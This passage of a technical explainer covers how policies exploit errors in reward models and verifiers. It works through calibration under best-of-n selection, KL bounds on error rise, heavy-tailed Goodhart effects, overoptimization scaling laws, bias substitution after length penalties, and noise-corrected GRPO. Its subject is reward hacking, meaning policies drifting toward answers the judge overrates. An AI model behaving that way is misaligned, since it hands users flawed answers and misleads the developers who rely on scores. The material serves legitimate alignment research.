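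In practice developers usually check calibration over all prompts together, and that weaker condition doesn't protect even best-of-n. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the judge can say only whether an answer "looks good":

| Prompt | Judge's verdict | Share of answers to such prompts | Share that are right | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Looks good | 80% | 95% | 0.85 |
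| Easy | Other | 20% | 85% | 0.29 |
| Hard | Looks good | 20% | 45% | 0.85 |
| Hard | Other | 80% | 15% | 0.29 |

The scores are calibrated over all prompts. Of the answers that look good, four in five come from easy prompts. 95% of those are right, compared with 45% of the rest, so 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85% of the answers that look good are right. The same calculation gives 29% for answers that don't look good.

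The policy now writes eight answers to each prompt, and the user gets one with the highest score. On easy prompts, at least one of the eight almost always looks good. On hard prompts, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. Hard prompts therefore produce 0.83/1.83, or about 45 percent, of the chosen answers that look good, up from 20 percent before selection. Only about 72 percent of all chosen answers that look good are right, but their score is still 0.85.

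The judge and the prompts are the same as before, but a hard prompt that yields a good-looking answer one time in five will usually yield at least one in eight tries. Selection raised overall accuracy from 57 to 67 percent and the average score from 57 to 80 percent, so more than half of the apparent improvement is error.

The covariance condition explains how a calibrated score can fail in this way. Calibration over all prompts makes the overall covariance between error and score zero, but here that zero is the sum of about +0.032 within prompts and −0.032 between prompts. The between-prompt part is negative because the judge underrates answers to easy prompts, which have high scores, and overrates answers to hard prompts, which have low scores. Optimization responds only to the within-prompt part, which is positive, so it favours overrated answers.

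Calibration over all prompts may still be worth having. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges of software repairs that were almost equally useful for picking the best of several attempts. Reinforcement learning improved smoothly with the first judge but collapsed with the second. The first judge's calibration error was a third of the second's, but it was also better at telling correct repairs from incorrect ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference in training was due to calibration.

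### A limit on how far the average error can rise

If the judge's errors have thin tails, the KL divergence limits how much damage optimization can do. Mroueh (2024) proved this limit for rewards in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, but the proof works for any number that can be computed from an answer, including the judge's error.

The result requires the errors to be sub-Gaussian under the starting policy. This means that there is a number σ_e such that, for every t,

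log E[exp(t(e − mean of e))] ≤ t²σ_e²/2

If large errors are, roughly speaking, no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_e, then no policy within K nats of the starting policy, whatever method produced it, can have an average error more than σ_e√(2K) above the starting policy's. The maximum rise is one σ_e at half a nat, two at 2 nats and four at 8 nats.

The proof takes a few lines, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a compact version for rewards. A standard inequality for KL divergence states that the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most K plus the log of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Setting f = t(e − mean of e) and dividing by t gives

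rise in average error ≤ K/t + tσ_e²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ_e, where it equals σ_e√(2K).

In the example with independent normal errors, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.83 nats from the base policy, so the limit on the rise in average error is 0.5 × √3.67, or 0.96. The actual rise was 0.40. A policy would come close to the limit only if it optimized the error itself. When a policy is tilted by a normal score, the rise is the limit multiplied by the correlation between error and score, which is 0.45 here. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) showed that the average score, by contrast, reaches its own √K limit under the best KL-penalized policy if scores are normal.

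Using the standard deviation of a judge's errors as σ_e would be a mistake, because rare large errors barely affect the standard deviation. Suppose a judge on a 1-to-10 scale overrates one answer in 1,000 by 9 points and scores all the others correctly. The standard deviation of its errors is only 0.28. A policy that wrote only the overrated answers would be log 1,000, or 6.9, nats from the starting policy. With σ_e set to 0.28, the formula limits the rise in average error to about 1.1 points, but the actual rise is 9. The smallest σ_e that satisfies the condition is about 2.4, which gives a limit of 9 points. An audit of a few hundred answers could easily include no overrated answers and so find no errors.

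The rise is still bounded when errors have somewhat fatter tails than a normal distribution, but the bound is looser. For a class that includes exponential tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to K, so the permitted rise eventually grows linearly with the number of nats.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

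The construction is simple. Choose a large threshold t and raise the probability of values above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities of everything else alone. The average rises by at least about c, because an event worth more than t now happens c/t of the time. The cost is about

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / (original chance of exceeding t)]

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t grows.

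Suppose a judge's errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and subtracting a constant then makes the average error zero. A policy can raise its average error by about 1.5 points by making errors above 100 happen 1 percent of the time, which requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. It can get the same rise with 0.013 nats by making errors above 1,000 happen 0.1 percent of the time. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a rise of 1.5 points would require at least 1.5 nats. A KL penalty would hardly discourage the first two policies, and 99 percent or more of their answers would look ordinary.

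The theorem shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training might not find them, and suspect that it would more often raise both the score and the KL divergence.

They also analysed selection directly, by examining the average quality of answers whose score exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this average approaches the quality of an ordinary answer, because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme error. If error is independent of quality and its tail is thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

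Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 short answers from Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would rise by about 0.02. These tests measured scores rather than errors, but heavy-tailed errors would normally produce heavy-tailed scores. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out rarer and larger errors.

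Judges that score from 1 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. But a bounded reward still allows the slower failure in the example above, where 7 nats were enough to fill the policy's output with answers overrated by 9 points.

### When true quality itself starts to fall

A rising average error doesn't mean that answers are getting worse. For true quality, the tilting formula gives

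d/dλ E[r] = E_x[Var(r | x) + Cov(e, r | x)]

Quality falls only when Cov(e, r) is below −Var(r). If quality and error are jointly normal, tilting moves their averages but leaves their variances and covariance unchanged, so a policy whose quality rises at the start keeps improving and overoptimization never occurs. The optimizer's curse alone therefore can't explain overoptimization, and the relation between error and quality must also change as the policy is optimized.

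Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns that true quality can follow as n grows: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The pattern depends on the average quality of answers at each score. If this average always rises with the score, a larger n always helps. If it drops among the very highest scores, quality improves at first and then declines, because with a large n the selected answer usually has one of those scores.

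One reason the best-scoring answers can be worse than those just below them is that they differ from the answers used to test the judge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) illustrates this with a traffic simulation in which the reward correlated well with the true goal for human-like driving. The optimized policy made cars stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps. Human drivers almost never do that, so the behaviour had hardly affected the original correlation.

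Kwa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. The reward models they tested had light tails, and quality would have kept rising if the errors had been light-tailed and independent of it, so error and quality are probably dependent. They also give an example in which the judge is unbiased at every level of quality. True quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and are zero on all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of these answers approaches 0 as the score rises, though the normal densities imply that it approaches 1. Either way, quality stops improving, whereas it would have kept rising with independent errors.

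A shortage of human data can also limit quality. Aouad and colleagues model a reward learned from M human comparisons between answers, and prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed a multiple of √log(pM), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond roughly log(pM) nats, a policy may still raise its score, but almost all of the further gain must be error.

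### Does the policy go exactly where the error is largest?

Optimization maximizes r + e, the true quality plus the judge's error, so it finds the largest e only if r has little effect on the choice. Arbuzov notes that in an auction where all bidders are judging the same item, the winner is the bidder with the largest error. When the items differ in quality, the winning item may not be the one with the largest error.

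The normal example shows how quickly. Keep the errors independent of quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the policy write 16 answers. The largest of the 16 errors averages 0.88. The table shows how close the chosen answer comes to it as the spread of true quality varies:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Average error of chosen answer | As a share of the largest error | Gain in true quality |
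|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 71% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 45% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 24% | 3.43 |

When the answers are equally good, the judge picks the one it overrates most. If quality varies four times as much as error, the chosen answer's error is only a quarter of the largest. Heavy-tailed errors are the exception because they dominate extreme scores even if quality varies a lot among ordinary answers. This assumes that the policy can produce the overrated answers.

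The first row may describe late training better than the last row does. As a policy improves, its answers to a given prompt often become more alike in quality. Once every answer to a mathematics problem is correct, true quality no longer varies, and any remaining difference in score is error. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four correct answers score 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.0, and the first scores higher only because the judge is biased towards its formatting. Its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

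## What happens to corrected scores under selection and reward optimization

Subtracting a judge's average error doesn't stop a policy from moving toward answers that the judge overrates, and by the covariance condition the policy usually will. Measuring how much error this adds requires experiments. The earliest experiments come from research on overoptimization. In October 2026, two studies tested a stronger correction by calibrating verifiers on single answers and then using them to choose among many.

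### Overoptimization with a judge that starts unbiased

Human labels are too expensive for tracking true quality across thousands of selected answers. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" judge, and defined its score as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold judge's labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold judge.

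To compare judges of different sizes, they shifted each judge's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, which gave every proxy zero average bias on the reference distribution. They also rescaled the proxies so that their implied preference probabilities fitted the gold judge's as well as possible. They made both adjustments after the experiments, since neither can change a best-of-n choice and neither was likely to matter in reinforcement learning. The results therefore also describe what happens to a judge corrected for its average bias.

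The proxy's score kept rising with optimization, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 2 nats (about 19 samples), then choosing from about 8,000 samples (8 nats) would give answers no better than a single sample. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

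The average judge error is the gap between the two scores. The proxy's score grew roughly in proportion to d, say as α′d, so for best-of-n the gap is about

(α′ − α)d + βd²

Gao and colleagues attribute the first term to ordinary selection on noise, as in the optimizer's curse, and the second mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The second term grows in proportion to the KL divergence, which is faster than the √K limit for thin-tailed errors. If the errors have thin tails, the formula must therefore stop holding at some point beyond the 10 nats the experiment covered.

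Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less under optimization against them. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Adding a KL penalty also didn't improve gold scores at a given KL divergence, though it raised proxy scores. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so stopping an unpenalized run at the same point would have done as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

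Their averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. The table shows results for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as a 12-million-parameter proxy picks from more and more answers. The last column treats the two scores as if they were on the same scale.

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 | +0.33 |
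| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.81 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | +1.23 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 | +0.63 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.40 |

The tornado, the most overrated answer in the table, wins for a while and then loses to answers with slightly higher scores and smaller errors. One would expect this if selection depends on the score rather than the error. The gold judge also makes a mistake, rating the pothole above the right answer, the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't detect such errors because it treats the gold judge as always right.

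### Correcting for length during training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same pattern in methods that have no separate judge. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit score, β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

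They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β. As a proxy for true quality, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates usually rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

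DPO is known to make answers longer, so Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction in its objective. The correction changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but win rates still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model had a lower raw win rate than the uncorrected one. It did better once win rates were adjusted for length, so some of its apparent disadvantage may come from GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries, though that bias doesn't explain the later decline.

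*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a likely reason why correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. Features that mislead a judge tend to occur together, so when a correction stops one from raising the score, training can push the policy toward another. In a case the paper reports from GRPO training, a length penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but the policy began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on the trivia questions of TriviaQA fell. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

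A length correction can still be worth making. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a learned score that favoured short answers. As length increased, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 among correct answers and from 0.37 to 0.17 among incorrect ones. The paper removed this bias to four different degrees and trained a policy on each version of the score. From the weakest correction to the strongest, answer length changed by −35.2, −4.2, +12.8 and +33.6 percent. The policy trained on the fully corrected score had the highest accuracy on held-out problems for most of the run.

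These length changes are some of the clearest evidence that a policy shifts toward whatever bias a correction leaves in the score. The reason answers grew by a third under the full correction is less clear. The correction may have overshot, or longer working may have helped the policy solve the problems.

### How much optimization a judge's training data can support

A judge trained on few human comparisons has larger errors, so it should tolerate less optimization. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of comparisons M, mentioned earlier, is one half of a law that also covers the KL divergence K. If the qualities of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain in true quality can't exceed

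σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is again the share of answers relevant to a prompt.

The part with K is the limit from the previous section, applied to true quality instead of error. The part with M comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model, the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of 2pM normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

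The law implies that the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the data, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons support about 7 nats and 300,000 support about 13. If one answer in a hundred is relevant, they support about 2.6 and 8.7 nats. Nobody can measure p for a real judge, because a real judge learns patterns that carry over from one answer to another. The law can therefore show how a KL budget should grow with the data, but not how large it should be.

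To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It compared answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave to 1,000 user-written prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers (a KL divergence of about 8 nats).

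The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, and the test didn't distinguish between the two. For the larger proxies, the test favoured √(log M). The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fits were slightly less close.

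The experiment supports the claim that adding comparisons gives slowly diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence for the full law because it measured each proxy at its peak, and finding the peak requires the gold judge. It also selected from fixed sets of answers and did not train a policy.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that if a judge's score for each answer is exactly the expected true quality given all the comparisons, its average score equals the average true quality under any policy based only on those comparisons. Optimization pressure beyond log(pM) nats would then neither raise nor lower true quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore comes from the judge making imperfect use of its data, not merely from a lack of data. In particular, a trained judge can give confident scores to answers unlike any in its training data.

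### Calibrating on single answers, then selecting

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) built a family of models that assign a probability to each possible answer to a question. Such a model can act as a verifier by giving the probability that another model's answer is correct. They ran best-of-n with nine verifiers, including four ordinary chat models, on arithmetic and reasoning problems.

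When a 9-billion-parameter verifier gave single answers an 80 to 90 percent probability of being correct, 92 percent of them were correct, so its estimates were slightly too low. When it picked the best of 32 answers to each problem, only 78 percent of the winners with probabilities in the same range were correct. The same score was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer after selection, though this doesn't mean that selection made the answers worse overall.

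This happened with more than one verifier. After Zhuang and colleagues calibrated the verifiers on single answers, the verifiers still overrated the answers selected by best-of-16 in 111 of 113 combinations of verifier and answering model. The gap between score and accuracy grew with n in all 126 runs.

The optimizer's curse is part of the explanation. The other part is that a winning score is evidence of how hard the problem is. If the best of 32 answers scores 0.85, the other 31 all scored lower, which suggests a hard problem. Zhuang and colleagues prove that accuracy at a given winning score never rises as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that answers to easier problems tend to score higher, and that an answer with a given score is more likely to be correct if the problem is easier.

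Among problems where the winning answer scores s, each additional candidate multiplies a problem's weight by the share of its answers that score below s. Suppose 60 percent of answers to an easy problem score below 0.85, and 95 percent of answers to a hard one do. Going from one candidate to 32 multiplies the easy problem's weight by 0.6³¹, or about one in 7.5 million, and the hard problem's weight by 0.95³¹, or about one in five. Almost every winner that scores 0.85 then comes from a hard problem. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where the judge rated only whether an answer "looks good".

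The data fit this account. Zhuang and colleagues took answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier had scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and sorted them by how easy the problem was, using the average score of the other answers to the same problem as a rough measure. Accuracy was 75.6 percent in the hardest third of the scale, 93.4 percent in the middle third and 98.3 percent in the easiest.

### Acceptance thresholds that stop holding

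Many systems use a verifier's score to decide whether to accept an answer without human review. The developer labels some answers, finds a threshold above which few are wrong, and accepts any later answer that scores higher. Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds on single answers so that, with 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of accepted answers would be wrong. When they applied these thresholds to the highest-scoring of 16 answers, more than 5 percent of accepted answers were wrong in 44 of 67 combinations of verifier and answering model.

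With best-of-32 selection on unfamiliar datasets, the error rate among accepted answers was 10.1 percent for the 4-billion-parameter verifier, 9.3 percent for the 9-billion one and 7.6 percent for the 27-billion one. Even the lowest of these rates was about 1.5 times the target.

In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) ran a similar test with much simpler verifiers. One, labeled "confidence" in the table, used statistics of the probabilities the answering model assigned to its own words. Another was a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the answering model's internal activations. Two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models solved grade-school math problems. Balaji set a threshold using single answers to half the problems, applied it to best-of-n winners on the other half, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The target was each model's ordinary error rate on such problems, 16 percent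 for Qwen3.5-4B and 10 percent for Qwen3-4B.

The table gives the error rate among accepted answers as a multiple of the target:

| Model and verifier | Splits that gave a threshold | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

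Three of the four verifiers met the target on single answers and missed it on best-of-32 winners. In the worst case, about 15 percent of the answers a probe accepted were wrong. The accuracy of the answers chosen with that probe also peaked at n = 2 and was about three points lower at n = 32, so this was overoptimization as well as score inflation. In the one case where the error rate didn't rise, the probe was good enough for selection to cut the policy's overall error rate from 20 to 12 percent.

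These multiples are less certain than Zhuang and colleagues' figures. In most splits, no threshold met the statistical standard and the procedure accepted nothing, so each row covers 3 to 14 percent of the splits. All the splits also reuse the same 149 or 243 problems. But for a given verifier, the same splits gave a threshold at every n, so chance differences between splits don't explain the rise from n = 1 to n = 32.

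The refusals also hid the failure. Balaji designed the procedure so that at most 10 percent of splits should give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. Even under best-of-32, the measured error rate exceeded the target in no more than 5.6 percent of splits, because a split that accepts nothing can't exceed it. A developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the guarantee still held under selection. Balaji therefore recommends reporting how often the procedure gives a threshold at all.

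Neither study trained a policy on the verifier's score. Best-of-32 selection produces a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the original policy, and it can only choose among answers sampled from that policy.

### Recalibrating on the selected answers

Both studies tried calibrating after selection as a remedy. Zhuang and colleagues call their version policy-aware calibration. They ran best-of-n on labelled problems, kept the winners, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a winner is correct. Its inputs are the winner's score, n, log n, and the average score of all the candidates, which indicates how hard the problem is. They then adjusted the predictions to match the observed accuracy.

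Policy-aware calibration removed most of the error. Calibration on single answers had left best-of-n winners overrated by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points, depending on the verifier and n. After policy-aware calibration, the error was between −1.2 and +0.3 points. Zhuang and colleagues also tested systems that send uncertain questions to a larger model or allow more time for reasoning. Across all 184 settings, the largest error in either direction was 2.7 points.

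They prove why the average candidate score helps. If a verifier is calibrated separately for every value of the information that decides which answer wins, selection can't make it miscalibrated. A regression on a few summary numbers only approximates this condition. When they applied a fitted correction to datasets that weren't used to fit it, the corrected scores still overrated winners by up to 6.1 points. They advise that changing n, the answering model or the type of task may require new labels and a new fit.

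The correction also doesn't change which answer is chosen. All candidates for a problem share the same n and the same average score, so the same answer wins as long as the corrected score rises with the original one. The developer only gets a more accurate estimate of that answer's quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of how far the chosen answer can fall short of the best one. If a judge gives its top score to all four answers to a prompt, the choice is random and its expected quality is 0.74, while the best of the four is worth 0.90. The judge's scores could still track quality well over the whole dataset if it is good at telling easy prompts from hard ones.

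*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) trained a verifier that reads all the candidate answers together. It picked correct answers more often than verifiers that read one answer at a time, and its scores for the answers it picked were better calibrated. Such a verifier can use the other answers as evidence about the problem from the start, whereas policy-aware calibration adds that evidence later through a single average.

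Setting new thresholds on selected answers also worked. In Zhuang and colleagues' test with the 5 percent target, none of the 67 combinations still exceeded the target. But in one of their routing tests, the new threshold rejected every answer that the 4-billion-parameter model had reasoned about.

Balaji found that drawback to be much larger in three of the four cases. Setting thresholds on best-of-32 winners made the guarantee valid again, but in those three cases the procedure accepted at most 0.5 percent of answers on average. In the fourth, the strong probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the accepted share rose from 9 to 22 percent because selection had already pushed the policy's error rate below the target.

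A shortage of labels explains much of this collapse. Balaji's procedure tries up to 20 thresholds and allows a 10 percent chance of failure in total, or 0.5 percent for each. If 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong, the chance that 51 in a row would be correct is 0.9⁵¹, or just under 0.5 percent. So for a target error rate of 10 percent, a threshold needs at least 51 labelled answers above it if all are correct, and more if any are wrong. Only 122 labelled problems were available for Qwen3-4B and 74 for Qwen3.5-4B.

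A more efficient procedure might therefore recover some of the loss. Balaji designed one that fixes its thresholds in advance and doesn't need to divide the allowance between them. On single answers, with a target of three quarters of the ordinary error rate, it raised the average share of answers accepted from 5 to 16 percent. Balaji didn't test it on best-of-n winners.

### Where the extra error sits

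An increase in average bias can come about in two ways. The policy may write more answers of a kind that the judge always overrated, or the judge may overrate the new answers within each kind more than it did the old ones. If kind k had share p_k and conditional bias b_k before optimization, and p′_k and b′_k after it, then

rise in average bias = Σ (p′_k − p_k) b_k + Σ p′_k (b′_k − b_k)

The first sum measures movement toward kinds of answer that were already overrated. In the earlier example of long and short answers, it accounts for the whole one-point rise. If the policy had kept the same mix but learned to write both long and short answers in a style that raised their scores by a point without improving them, the second sum would account for the whole rise. The average score and average quality would be the same in both cases.

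The main curves in this section show only the total gap. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between proxy and gold scores at each KL divergence, but not which kinds of answers produced it. The two October 2026 studies likewise measured how far accuracy fell short of the score or the target. They show that calibration on single answers often fails under selection, but not that the selected answers are the kinds the verifier overrated most.

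Zhuang and colleagues' comparison of easy and hard problems comes closest, because it finds that overrated answers are concentrated on the hard ones. But best-of-n returns one answer to every problem, so the shares of easy and hard answers can't change. If the kinds are "easy" and "hard", the first sum is zero and the second accounts for the whole rise in average bias. Finding a nonzero first sum would require sorting answers to the same problem into kinds, for instance by length, tone or type of mistake.

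Policies did shift toward the remaining bias in training runs with length corrections. Answers became shorter when the score favoured short ones, and more confident when a penalty meant that longer answers no longer scored higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends routinely measuring these changes. A developer testing a correction would optimize at least two different policies against it and report changes in length, expressed confidence and flattery alongside accuracy.

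The split also matters for choosing a remedy. Conditional biases measured before optimization are enough to correct an optimized policy's average score for the first sum. They contain no information about the second sum, so correcting for it requires labels on the new answers.

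## Which judge errors a policy learns to exploit

Two judges can make mistakes equally often and still produce very different policies. To find out why, researchers take a verifier that is always right, corrupt its verdicts in a known way, and track the policy's true accuracy as it trains. Most of these experiments use verdicts of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), which keeps the math simple.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

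A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers rejected. Youden's J, which appeared earlier as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

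### Why random errors only weaken the learning signal

If errors are random, the average score of an answer with true quality r (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) is

average score = (false-positive rate) + J × r

The earlier judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, so J = 0.6. Wrong answers score 0.3 on average and correct ones 0.9. Subtracting the group's mean removes the false-positive rate and leaves J × (r − mean of r), which is 0.6 times the signal from a perfect verifier. No kind of wrong answer scores better than any other, so the policy can raise its score only by being right more often.

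This is consistent with the earlier finding that keeping only the answers this judge accepts raises its average error from 0.06 to 0.18. Selection keeps the particular answers the judge wrongly accepted, whereas training uses the verdicts to change the policy, which then writes new answers. The judge's random errors on those answers are independent of its old ones. If a share p of the new answers is correct, the average error is 0.3 − 0.4p, which falls as the policy improves.

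GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which random errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient is then multiplied by J times the ratio of the true standard deviation to the noisy one. For the judge above, this factor is 0.62 when 60 percent of answers are correct, 0.39 when 95 percent are, and 0.28 when 5 percent are. Random errors therefore shrink the gradient most when nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. The paper also proves that with a fixed KL penalty, training settles at a lower accuracy than it would with correct rewards, and more training can't close the gap.

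The sign of J matters most. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues model training as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning, in which the policy learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation matched this model, but that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, the score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

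Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, which J alone doesn't predict. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that sampling many more answers per prompt didn't close the accuracy gap that random errors caused in two small Qwen models. Random errors can impair learning, but they don't steer the policy toward a particular kind of wrong answer.

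### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, training can compensate for the weaker signal with the backward correction, which applies the sensitivity-specificity formula to each verdict. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but skips the division. The correction then multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.67 here. For ordinary GRPO, they divided by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had.

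Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed a backward correction and a forward correction. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 0.1, accepted answers get a weight of 0.1 and rejected answers get −0.9. Correct answers then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers, those average 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, which is −J. Whatever the false-positive rate is, the average for correct answers exceeds the average for wrong ones by J, so correct answers score higher as long as J is positive. The false-negative rate is also easier to measure during training, for example by sending a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier.

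According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Cai and colleagues reported that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 percent when a verifier rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction with real reward models whose scores they converted to accept-or-reject decisions. The largest gain in mathematics was 6.7 points, from 52.5 to 59.2 percent, for Llama-3.2-1B with a reward model that accepted 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of correct ones. The largest gain in code was 1.5 points.

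Some of these gains may be due to chance. In one comparison, they applied the backward correction to ordinary GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation. They prove that this leaves every advantage unchanged, so accuracy should not have changed either. It fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. They interpreted the drop as evidence that the adjustment is necessary, but variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. Most of their gains with real reward models were smaller than 3.7 points.

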